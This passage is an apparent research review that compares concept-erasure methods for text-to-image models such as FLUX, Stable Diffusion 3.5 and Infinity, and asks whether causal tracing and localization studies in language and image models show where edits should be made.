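Each encoder's embedding layer gives a token a fixed vector before any attention. After the encoders, a linear projection fits the text vectors to the generator's width, and a small MLP processes the CLIP summary, as described in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*. Four papers from 2026 test edits at different points along this path, and their results seem at first to conflict.

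### Ten objects at the embedding layer

Zhang and colleagues applied UCE and their own double projections to the embedding layers of FLUX's text encoders. At that point "church" has the same vector in every prompt, so a constraint on that one vector protects the word everywhere. They erased the ten Imagenette objects one at a time, with these results in percent:

| | Unedited | UCE | Double projections |
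|---|---|---|---|
| Church still recognized | 99 | 63 | 12 |
| Gas pump | 100 | 73 | 0 |
| Golf ball | 100 | 76 | 1 |
| Garbage truck | 98 | 21 | 0 |
| Other six objects, average | 84.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Drop in accuracy on objects not erased | – | 2.2 | 0.6 |

(The paper's text gives UCE's drop on the other objects as 23.9%, but that is its average for the erased objects.)

Three of the four concepts on which UCE fails have two-word names, and UCE's code replaces only the last token. With the replacements that Zhang and colleagues list, "gas pump" becomes something like "gas dispenser", another name for the same machine. "Church" is a single word, so it needs a different explanation. UCE's least-squares compromise is a more likely cause than its linearity, because double projections are also linear and act on the same layer. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that linear projections may not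 capture the geometry of a flow model such as FLUX.

Both methods harmed other objects less on FLUX than on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the drops were 6.7 and 2.4 points. This fits the argument for editing early, but the model differed as well as the layer, so the choice of layer may not explain the improvement.

These edits work much like renaming an object before the encoder reads the prompt. They avoid FLUX's shared attention, so their success doesn't show that one can edit the attention matrices.

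### Famous names and nudity

Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, tested UCE on both narrow and broad concepts in FLUX.1-dev, the openly released version of the model. For people and cartoon characters, the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Flash counted how many of 100 images still showed the target. For nudity and gore, automatic detectors measured the percentage of unsafe images:

| Target | Unedited | UCE | GEM |
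|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Angela Merkel | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Stitch | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Son Goku | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Nudity, simple prompts | 77 | 73 | 10 |
| Nudity, I2P prompts | 20.2 | 18.7 | 6.8 |
| Gore, simple prompts | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Gore, T2I-RiskyPrompts | 83.9 | 79.8 | 50.8 |

UCE erased each name in about 12 seconds. It was also the best method overall for cartoon characters. After it removed Son Goku, Gemini still recognized Pikachu, Naruto and Snoopy in 95% of their images, compared with 77% after GEM.

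GEM is a training method. FLUX predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the latent, instead of the noise. For an unsafe prompt $c$ and a safe replacement $\hat c$, GEM trains the new velocity $v_\theta$ against a frozen copy $v_{\theta^*}$ of the original model:

$$L=\max\big(0,\ \lVert v_\theta(c)-v_{\theta^*}(\hat c)\rVert-\eta\,\lVert v_\theta(c)-v_{\theta^*}(c)\rVert\big).$$

The first distance pulls the prediction toward the safe prompt's, and the second pushes it away from the unsafe prompt's. For nudity, $\eta=1$, so the loss reaches zero once the prediction is at least as close to the safe velocity as to the unsafe one. GEM took about three and a half minutes for nudity.

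Grebe and colleagues conclude that UCE suppressed explicit content in only 27 of the 100 images from simple prompts. That count overstates UCE's effect, because 23 of the unedited model's images already had no explicit content.

The contrast between names and nudity resembles UCE's results on Stable Diffusion, where a prompt could produce nudity without using the edited word. One of the simple prompts here is "a photo of a naked person", so editing only "nudity" might not cover even an obvious synonym like "naked".

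Grebe and colleagues left UCE out of their test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 because it is "not trivially adaptable" to that model. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* applies UCE to the same model and reports substantial removal of objects, so the architecture makes the edit awkward but not impossible.

### Moving a retrained CLIP encoder into FLUX

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) introduces HiRM, which trains only the first block of the CLIP encoder. Lee and colleagues chose that block based on Basu and colleagues' causal tracing. HiRM updates the weights by gradient descent, so it isn't a closed-form edit.

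They began with Diff-QuickFix on Stable Diffusion. For nudity, it cut the share of flagged images from 24.8% to 7.1% but lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 0.310 to 0.273. When they instead trained the first block's own output toward random vectors, only 0.75% of images were flagged, but the CLIP score collapsed to 0.187. HiRM therefore keeps the training in the first block and puts the loss on the last:

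$$L=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert h_t^{(L)}-a\,\hat r_t\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $h_t^{(L)}$ is the encoder's final vector for token $t$ of a prompt that contains the concept, $\hat r_t$ is a random direction, and $a$ sets its length. In a second version, the targets are the vectors of a broader concept, such as "painting" for Van Gogh.

Their ablation varies the layer where the loss applies but always trains the first block. It supports their choice of layer for the loss, but it doesn't test whether the first block, chosen by causal tracing, is the right one to train.

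Lee and colleagues then put the encoder into FLUX with no further training. They measured nudity on user-written I2P prompts and on two kinds of adversarial prompt, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion:

| | Unedited FLUX | Diff-QuickFix | UCE | HiRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, three versions (%) | 87–88 | 52–64 | 62–66 | 38–44 |
| MMA-Diffusion (%) | 25.4 | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| I2P (%) | 4.49 | 4.44 | 3.27 | 3.23 |
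| CLIP score, ordinary captions | 0.308 | 0.306 | 0.309 | 0.308 |

Lee and colleagues report a reduction of nearly 50% with no change in CLIP score. That roughly matches the result on Ring-A-Bell, where the rate fell by 49% to 57%, but on I2P it fell by only 28%. UCE did about as well as HiRM on both I2P and MMA-Diffusion. Diff-QuickFix did almost nothing on I2P but halved the rate on MMA-Diffusion, so the "limited performance" that Lee and colleagues describe depends on the prompts.

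The structure of FLUX may explain this pattern. A new CLIP encoder changes only the summary vector, and T5 still supplies the full prompt. Ring-A-Bell searches for strings of tokens that resemble a concept to an encoder such as CLIP, but those strings may not resemble the concept to T5. If so, changing CLIP would weaken them more than an ordinary sentence, which both encoders can represent.

HiRM may transfer to FLUX better than Diff-QuickFix because HiRM's loss covers the text encoder's final output, from which FLUX takes its summary of the prompt. Diff-QuickFix doesn't check that output.

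HiRM also combines well with methods that change the generator. Adding it to ESD on FLUX cut the success rate of one Ring-A-Bell set from 41% to 13%. Combining it with SPEED on Stable Diffusion had a larger side effect. After SPEED had erased 50 celebrities, adding HiRM's nudity-erasing encoder reduced recognition of the other celebrities from 88.5% to 79.3%.

### Three measurements of UCE on FLUX

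Most of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of concept. UCE can remove Einstein, Stitch and many objects from FLUX, and it struggles with nudity. But results for nudity also differ, even on the same model and prompts from the same benchmark, I2P:

| | Grebe and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | *Concept Removal* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they count | Images with a detection | Images with a detection | Detections in three categories |
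| Detector threshold | 0.6 | 0.45 | – |
| Before UCE | 20.2% | 4.49% | 605 |
| After UCE | 18.7% | 3.27% | 173 |
| Reduction | 7% | 27% | 71% |

Grebe and colleagues used only the 931 I2P prompts associated with nudity, which probably explains their higher starting rate. Results also depend on whether a study counts detections or unsafe images. If an edit reduced the detections in each of 100 images from three to one, the number of detections would fall by two thirds while the share of unsafe images stayed the same.

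The edits probably also differed in strength. Grebe and colleagues found an FID of 2.47 between the original model's images and the edited model's, so their version of UCE changed FLUX very little. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, FID rose from 21.3 to 30.7 after the edit. The two measurements use different reference images, but they suggest the second edit was much stronger.

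The choice of matrices may partly explain the gap. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* applies UCE to the key and value matrices "in all cross-attention layers", and Grebe and colleagues also describe UCE as rewriting cross-attention projections. Both descriptions are ambiguous for a model without separate cross-attention. Lee and colleagues kept UCE's default settings. The three results reported for UCE may therefore come from three different edits. Testing all three with the same detector would show how much of the gap comes from the measurement.

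### An easier case: Infinity

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* covers Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and two sizes of Infinity, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. Infinity is an autoregressive image generator, which builds a picture from discrete codes and predicts each from the codes before it, much as a language model predicts words:

$$p(z\mid y)=\prod_i p(z_i\mid z_{<i},\,y),$$

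where $y$ is the prompt and $z_i$ the $i$-th code. In Infinity the codes are single bits, arranged from a coarse version of the picture to finer ones.

Infinity is newer than Stable Diffusion 1.4 but suits closed-form editing just as well, because a Flan-T5 encoder computes the token vectors once and every layer reads those same vectors through cross-attention. UCE's equation therefore applies unchanged, since it does not depend on denoising. The editing procedure was the same for all four models, with the empty token as the replacement and unrelated words on the preserved list.

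LocoEdit's layer search assumes fixed text vectors, so the researchers had to change it for the two diffusion transformers. For 100 MS-COCO captions, they set the keys and values to zero in three consecutive layers at a time and measured the drop in CLIP score. They used the results to select layers 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and layers 1 to 3 in FLUX. But random captions can identify only layers that matter for prompts in general, not the layers that control Van Gogh's style, so a poor result for LocoEdit on these models is weak evidence against localized editing.

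### Replacing the layer after the encoder

The paper's own method, BLOCK, replaces the projection between the text encoder and the generator. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 it also replaces the MLP that processes the summary vector. The substitute is a transcoder, a two-layer network trained to reproduce the old layer's output from a few active features:

$$z=\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

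The feature vector $z$ is 16 times as long as the input $x$. TopK keeps the 32 largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. Each feature adds its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to the output. To erase a concept, the researchers pair the features active for its tokens with those active for the empty token and overwrite the columns.

Suppose "Gogh" activates two features, with strengths 4 and 2, and the empty token activates two others, with strengths 1 and 3. The edit replaces the first column for "Gogh" with a quarter of the empty token's first column, and the second with one and a half times the empty token's second. When "Gogh" activates its features again, the output equals the empty token's. The edit is calculated directly, although the transcoder itself needs training. It can also affect other words, because any word that activates one of those features uses the altered column too.

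To score the edits, the paper reports how often LLaVA, a vision-language model, does *not* find the erased concept in an image. The unedited models also sometimes fail to draw it. The "No edit" column subtracts LLaVA's accuracy on their images from 100%:

| Model and target | No edit | LocoEdit | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, style | 37.9 | 41.5 | 61.8 | 69.6 |
| FLUX, style | 68.2 | 66.5 | 67.4 | 88.6 |
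| Infinity-2B, style | 61.2 | 81.3 | 68.6 | 86.8 |
| Infinity-8B, style | 36.8 | 80.1 | 76.8 | 85.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, object | 5.7 | 37.9 | 84.5 | 68.0 |
| FLUX, object | 4.7 | 35.8 | 87.5 | 93.2 |
| Infinity-2B, object | 4.4 | 85.7 | 72.5 | 91.2 |
| Infinity-8B, object | 3.6 | 88.7 | 75.4 | 90.2 |

On this measure, neither UCE nor LocoEdit removed styles from FLUX. LLaVA misses the style in 67% of the images after UCE editing, but it also misses it in 68% of the images without any edit. UCE did remove objects from FLUX, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results at a different layer.

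The closed-form methods UCE and LocoEdit both work on Infinity, but they damage other concepts. After UCE erased one object, LLaVA recognized the others in about 69% of images, down from 96%. LocoEdit did similar damage. With BLOCK, LLaVA recognized the other objects in 84.5% of images from the smaller model and 95.7% from the larger. Infinity's text encoder belongs to the T5 family, as does DeepFloyd's, and LocoEdit produced nonsense on DeepFloyd. The bidirectional attention in these encoders may contribute to the damage in Infinity too.

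When ten objects were removed in sequence on FLUX, UCE and LocoEdit each lost about 15 to 20 points on a score that combines removal and retention. Both methods compute each new edit from the weights left by the previous one, with no term to protect that earlier edit. BLOCK gives the same result whether the removals are simultaneous or sequential, and its score stayed above 70% on every model.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, BLOCK also resisted adversarial prompts better than LocoEdit and UCE. The Ring-A-Bell attack succeeded 58% of the time against the original model, 57% against LocoEdit, 43% against UCE and 25% against BLOCK. On the larger Infinity model, it succeeded 56% of the time against the original and 20% to 24% against the three methods.

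Training the transcoders takes about 90 minutes for FLUX and 11 for the smaller Infinity. Each removal then takes about a second or less. UCE and LocoEdit need no such training. When the training set included only five of the ten styles, BLOCK scored 71% on those five and 53% on the others, compared with about 38% for an unedited Stable Diffusion 3.5.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* calls the edit "non-removable even under white-box access" because the generator can't run without the layer that BLOCK replaces. This claim holds for someone who has only the edited files, but, as with Diff-QuickFix, anyone can copy the original layer back from the public weights.

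## Whether localization tells an editor where to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a language model stores a fact shows where to edit it. The strength of a causal trace at a layer barely predicted whether an edit at that layer would succeed. Meng and colleagues had found that, on average, both tracing and editing favoured the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. But averages can agree even if, for each individual fact, the tracing peak is unrelated to the best place to edit.

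### Tracing and editing 652 facts

Hase and colleagues used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact they restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time and divided the indirect effect by the total effect. They took the largest value over all tokens, which gave one number per layer, the tracing effect. They then used ROME to insert a false fact, such as a wrong city for a university, at one of nine layers between 1 and 28. If $o'$ is the false answer, and $\mathbb P$ and $\hat{\mathbb P}$ are the probabilities before and after the edit, the rewrite score is

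$$\frac{\hat{\mathbb P}[o']-\mathbb P[o']}{1-\mathbb P[o']},$$

so a score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of the new answer.

Facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to rewrite there, though they should have been if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. For many facts, tracing peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well away from the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit in GPT-J.

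The team also fitted regressions to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. Layer choice alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, even though the combined regression let tracing have a different effect at each layer.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because most of the variation probably comes from failures at layer 28, the last layer tested. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other tested layer, which left little for tracing to predict. Scores on paraphrased prompts are a fairer test because they varied more for reasons other than the layer. For these scores, the layer explained 27.9% of the variation, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. Tracing helped slightly more, but it would still be a poor guide for an editor.

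Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to bring it closer to tracing. They tried each task with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning, which changed either one layer or five. The table shows the method for which tracing helped most in each task, with the percentage of variation in rewrite scores explained:

| Task | Method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact | Fine-tuning, five layers | 77.5 | 77.7 |
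| Restore the answer the model gave under noise | ROME | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| Erase a fact | Fine-tuning, one layer | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Strengthen a known fact | Fine-tuning, five layers | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Produce the right answer despite a noised subject | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4 | 66.6 |

The last task, called Fact Forcing, is the exception. It uses the same noised input as tracing and also aims to raise the probability of the right answer. Tracing added 3.2 percentage points there, a statistically significant but small gain. Nobody needs this kind of edit in practice. Erasure is more relevant to image generators, and tracing added at most 0.3 points for that task.

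The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for a different localization method that sets activations to zero. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where one would most expect tracing to help.

The choice of layer still matters, and the best layer depends on what an editor wants to preserve. Edits to later layers were generally better at avoiding essence drift, in which changing one property of a subject changes what the subject is, but edits to earlier layers mostly scored better on the other measures.

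### Random heads can work too

A successful edit can mislead researchers, who often take it as evidence that they have found the right location. Wang and Veitch (2025) show this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, using 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

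Following earlier work, they trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads whose classifiers were most accurate. The basic edit adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output, in the direction that separates true from false answers. They compared editing these heads with editing 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the selected heads gave much better results on a score that combines truthfulness and informativeness ($p=1.6\times10^{-8}$), and editing the random heads often had no noticeable effect.

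The case for localization weakened when Wang and Veitch replaced the basic edit with an optimized one. They trained a small weight change to make true answers more likely than false ones, and allowed it to act only through a given set of heads. At the heads localization had selected, this worked about as well as a trained edit with no restriction on heads. But it often worked just as well at the same random heads that had seemed useless with the basic edit. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the unrestricted edit, and the classifier had not been especially accurate on any of those five.

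The location still made some difference, since the other 19 heads did not match it. But if the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's heads would work, so it makes little sense to say that truthfulness is located in any one of them. The edits were also somewhat less local than "single head" suggests. In the published procedure, the edit acts through one head, but its strength can depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer.

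This experiment shows that a comparison with random locations can give the wrong answer if the edit is weak. The Diff-QuickFix comparison across layers used a fairly weak edit. The experiment doesn't test causal tracing, because the classifiers measure only whether information is readable from a head's output.

### The image editors compared

The image results look inconsistent if each successful edit is supposed to reveal where the model stores a concept:

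| Editor | Where it edits | How researchers chose the location | Results elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-QuickFix | First self-attention layer of the text encoder | Causal tracing | Failed at the other 11 self-attention layers |
| ReFACT | MLP layer 7 or 9 of the text encoder | Validation search | At least 90% efficacy at every layer from 0 to 10 |
| TIME and UCE | All cross-attention layers | Architecture | – |
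| LocoEdit | A few cross-attention layers | Prompt swaps | Editing all layers sometimes gave the wrong picture |
| Fine-tuning of PixArt-α | 5 of 28 blocks | Attention scores | Training all 28 removed styles about as well |

The clearest comparison is on Stable Diffusion 1, where Diff-QuickFix edits one matrix in the text encoder and LocoEdit edits four in the U-Net. The two methods removed artists' styles about equally well without changing any of the same weights. If a style is stored in only one place, at least one of the methods must therefore remove it without changing that place.

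Tracing would also have steered editors away from cross-attention, where TIME, UCE and LocoEdit all edit successfully.

The editing technique matters even at a fixed location. Arad and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning on the same MLP matrix that ReFACT edits, and the model then forgot other things when a prompt contained several concepts. They also found that ROME's method of optimizing the edit value worked poorly in the CLIP encoder, so they designed a new loss. When an edit at some layer fails, the technique may therefore be more to blame than the layer.

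### A strong edit can override other layers

ReFACT optimizes its edit value, while Diff-QuickFix copies its value from another caption. This difference could explain why ReFACT works at many layers and Diff-QuickFix at only one.

A simplified model with three layers shows how. Suppose each layer adds to a score that is positive when the model draws Trump and negative when it draws Biden. The layers contribute 2, 5 and 1, for a total of 8. A copied value for "Joe Biden" reverses the contribution of the edited layer, while an optimized value can be as large as necessary:

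| Edited layer | Original contribution | Total after a copied value | Total after an optimized value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4, still Trump | −1, Biden |
| 2 | 5 | −2, Biden | −1, Biden |
| 3 | 1 | 6, still Trump | −1, Biden |

If noise reduced all three contributions to zero, restoring one layer at a time would return 2, 5 and 1. Tracing would correctly pick layer 2 for the copied value, but would be no help in choosing a layer for the optimized one. (Real layers also respond to changes in earlier ones, which gives an edit at the first layer an extra advantage.)

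The best evidence for this explanation comes from Alpaca-7B, where Wang and Veitch kept the random heads fixed and changed only the edit. ROME also optimizes its edit value through the later layers, and it succeeded at nearly every layer of GPT-J. Hase and colleagues likewise suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model has accumulated over five or ten others. They question the broader idea that almost any layer could hold a given fact, because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly.

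For image generators, the explanation is still an inference, because ReFACT and Diff-QuickFix also edit different types of matrix. ReFACT's combined score for generality and specificity also varied somewhat between layers, so the choice of layer may affect an edit's side effects even when almost any layer can make the basic change.

### Information can pass through a layer that doesn't store it

Hase and colleagues explain their result differently. In their view, tracing shows where a model's activations carry a fact, but not where to intervene to change it.

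Suppose one layer looks up the president's name, the next copies it to another token, and a third uses it to produce the answer. Restoring the right activation at any of these layers can recover the answer, although only the first performs the lookup. An editor could change the lookup, but could also make the copying layer write a different name whenever it receives the president's. Both restoration and editing can therefore succeed at a layer that never stored the fact.

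This fits the trace of Stable Diffusion's text encoder surprisingly well, where the causal state was the output of a self-attention layer. Arad and colleagues chose to edit MLPs partly because many researchers think MLPs store knowledge while self-attention passes and copies it. On that view, Basu and colleagues found an early point through which the subject's information passes to the rest of the encoder. That is an inference from the usual roles of these layers, and Basu and colleagues' experiment doesn't test it.

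The same objection applies to claims based on editing alone, such as Arad and colleagues' conclusion that the encoder's lower layers encode emotions more.

### Do a few neurons hold a memorized image?

Controlling an output is also different from storing what the output needs. A component controls an image if changing the component changes what the model generates for a given prompt. To show that the component stores the image, one would have to show that no prompt can make the model produce the image without it.

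Some captions make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a training image almost exactly. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) used 500 captions known to cause copying to look for the neurons responsible. A neuron here is one entry of a value vector in cross-attention.

For each caption, their method first flags neurons with unusual activations and switches them off until the copying stops. It then switches them back on, first by layer and then one by one, and leaves off only those that would restart the copying. To measure copying quickly, it compares the model's first denoising step across different starting noises. A memorized caption gives similar predictions each time, because the different noises lead to the same picture.

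For exact copies, the median was four neurons. Switching them off lowered the similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. For 28 captions, one neuron was enough. When the model reproduced only part of a picture, such as its layout, the median was 21.

This is much stronger evidence of localization than a comparison of CLIP scores, and it includes the random control that many editing studies lack. But it is evidence about what controls the copying, not about where the images are stored. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net, such as its convolutional layers, then carry it out. Two neurons, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the exactly copied images. Each has only 768 incoming weights,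 so it can hardly contain many detailed pictures by itself.

Some of the same researchers later challenged the idea that memorization is local at all. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, checked whether models could still reproduce an image after researchers had removed the weights supposedly responsible. They tested the original captions and also searched for other text vectors that might lead to the same picture. Besides NeMo they tested Wanda, a pruning method from language models, which removes weights in the feed-forward layers. The table gives the percentage of images that the model reproduced in at least one of ten attempts:

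| Model | Original caption | Other text vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98 | – |
| After NeMo | 20 | 99 |
| After Wanda | 0 | 72 |
| After their fine-tuning of the whole model | – | 2 |

The same search almost never reproduced pictures that the model had not memorized, so the text vectors were not simply supplying the images. The pruned models must still have contained most of the information needed to draw the memorized pictures, and pruning had mainly broken the connection from the caption to that information.

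Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorization isn't confined to a small set of weights. They found 100 widely scattered text vectors that all produced the same memorized image. The activations these vectors caused differed from one another about as much as those caused by the captions of different memorized images, and the pruning methods selected different weights for different vectors.

Some of this follows from the architecture, because an attention value in cross-attention is a text vector multiplied by a fixed matrix, so very different text vectors will usually give very different activations there. The measurements in the U-Net's other layers are more informative, but they cover only the first denoising step. NeMo and Wanda also search different kinds of layer, so they could not have selected the same weights. The results rule out a single local trigger, but they are weaker evidence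 about whether the picture's details are concentrated somewhere later in the computation.

The success of whole-model fine-tuning doesn't settle this either, because it trained the model against many text vectors for each image as well as changing more weights. Other fine-tuning methods did much worse. ESD and Concept Ablation, which were designed for broad concepts, still allowed 98% and 97% of the images to return, and a method for removing individual images allowed 39%. Using the same text vectors to train only the weights NeMo selects would help show whether changing more weights is necessary.

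The distinction between control and storage probably applies to concept erasure too, although a memorized picture differs from a style or an object. A model can lose one photograph of a car and still draw cars. After Diff-QuickFix redirected "Eiffel Tower", prompts about Paris still produced the tower. LocoGen's prompt swaps identify layers that control a style, but don't test whether those layers store its visual details.

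### When finding a location helps

The best case for localization is that an editor who wants to change the output for ordinary prompts needs a good control point, whether or not that location stores anything. Some methods seem to find one. The neurons NeMo located were far more effective than random ones. Staniszewski and colleagues trained three located layers of Stable Diffusion XL to render text better, and no other set of three adjacent layers did nearly as well. They used gradient training, so even an optimized change can depend on where it is made.

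Hase and colleagues also credit causal tracing with drawing attention to the MLPs at the last subject token, and ROME does work better on average when it edits at that token. Tracing may help an editor choose the kind of component and the token, even if it doesn't show which layer to edit for a particular fact.

Localization should be most useful when the test closely resembles the edit, as LocoGen's temporary prompt swap resembles LocoEdit's permanent change to the same layers. Fact Forcing fits this pattern, since it is the task most like tracing and the one where tracing helped most. But resemblance alone isn't enough. The gain on Fact Forcing was small, and *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* reports that the swap worked on DeepFloyd but the edit failed.

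The value of localization also depends on how long each edit takes. Localization saves little time when an editor can try a one-second edit at every layer, and more when each edit requires minutes or hours of training. Basu, Zarei and their colleagues report benefits from changing only a few layers, but this is weaker evidence for localization, since the benefits may come from the small size of the change rather than its location.

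### How to test this on an image generator

Researchers could adapt the GPT-J experiment to Stable Diffusion 1.5 using 200 styles, objects and people that the model draws reliably. For each concept, they would apply LocoGen's swap to each of the 15 pairs of adjacent cross-attention layers and record how often the concept disappears. They would then apply LocoEdit to the same pair in a fresh copy of the model and measure the result on prompts and starting noises they had not used for the swap. Otherwise, a lucky starting noise could make both measurements look good.

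With ten images each for the swap, the edit and a set of neighbouring concepts, the experiment would need 90,000 images, which would take roughly as much compute as one full trace of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The regression would measure how well the layer pair alone predicts success, and how much the swap result for that concept adds. If the swap result added nothing, an editor could use the same good pair for every concept and skip the search.

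The edits should be weak enough that some fail, because near-perfect scores made the GPT-J result hard to interpret. Researchers should measure success with a classifier or human raters rather than CLIP scores.

The same design could test whether optimized edits work regardless of where a concept is stored. Researchers would trace each concept separately and make every edit in the text encoder with both a copied value and an optimized one, at both the self-attention and the MLP layers. If optimized edits do work regardless of location, tracing should predict where copied values work but be much worse at predicting where optimized values work. If tracing predicted neither, the success of Diff-QuickFix at layer 0 would probably be due more to that layer's early position than to where the encoder stores a concept.
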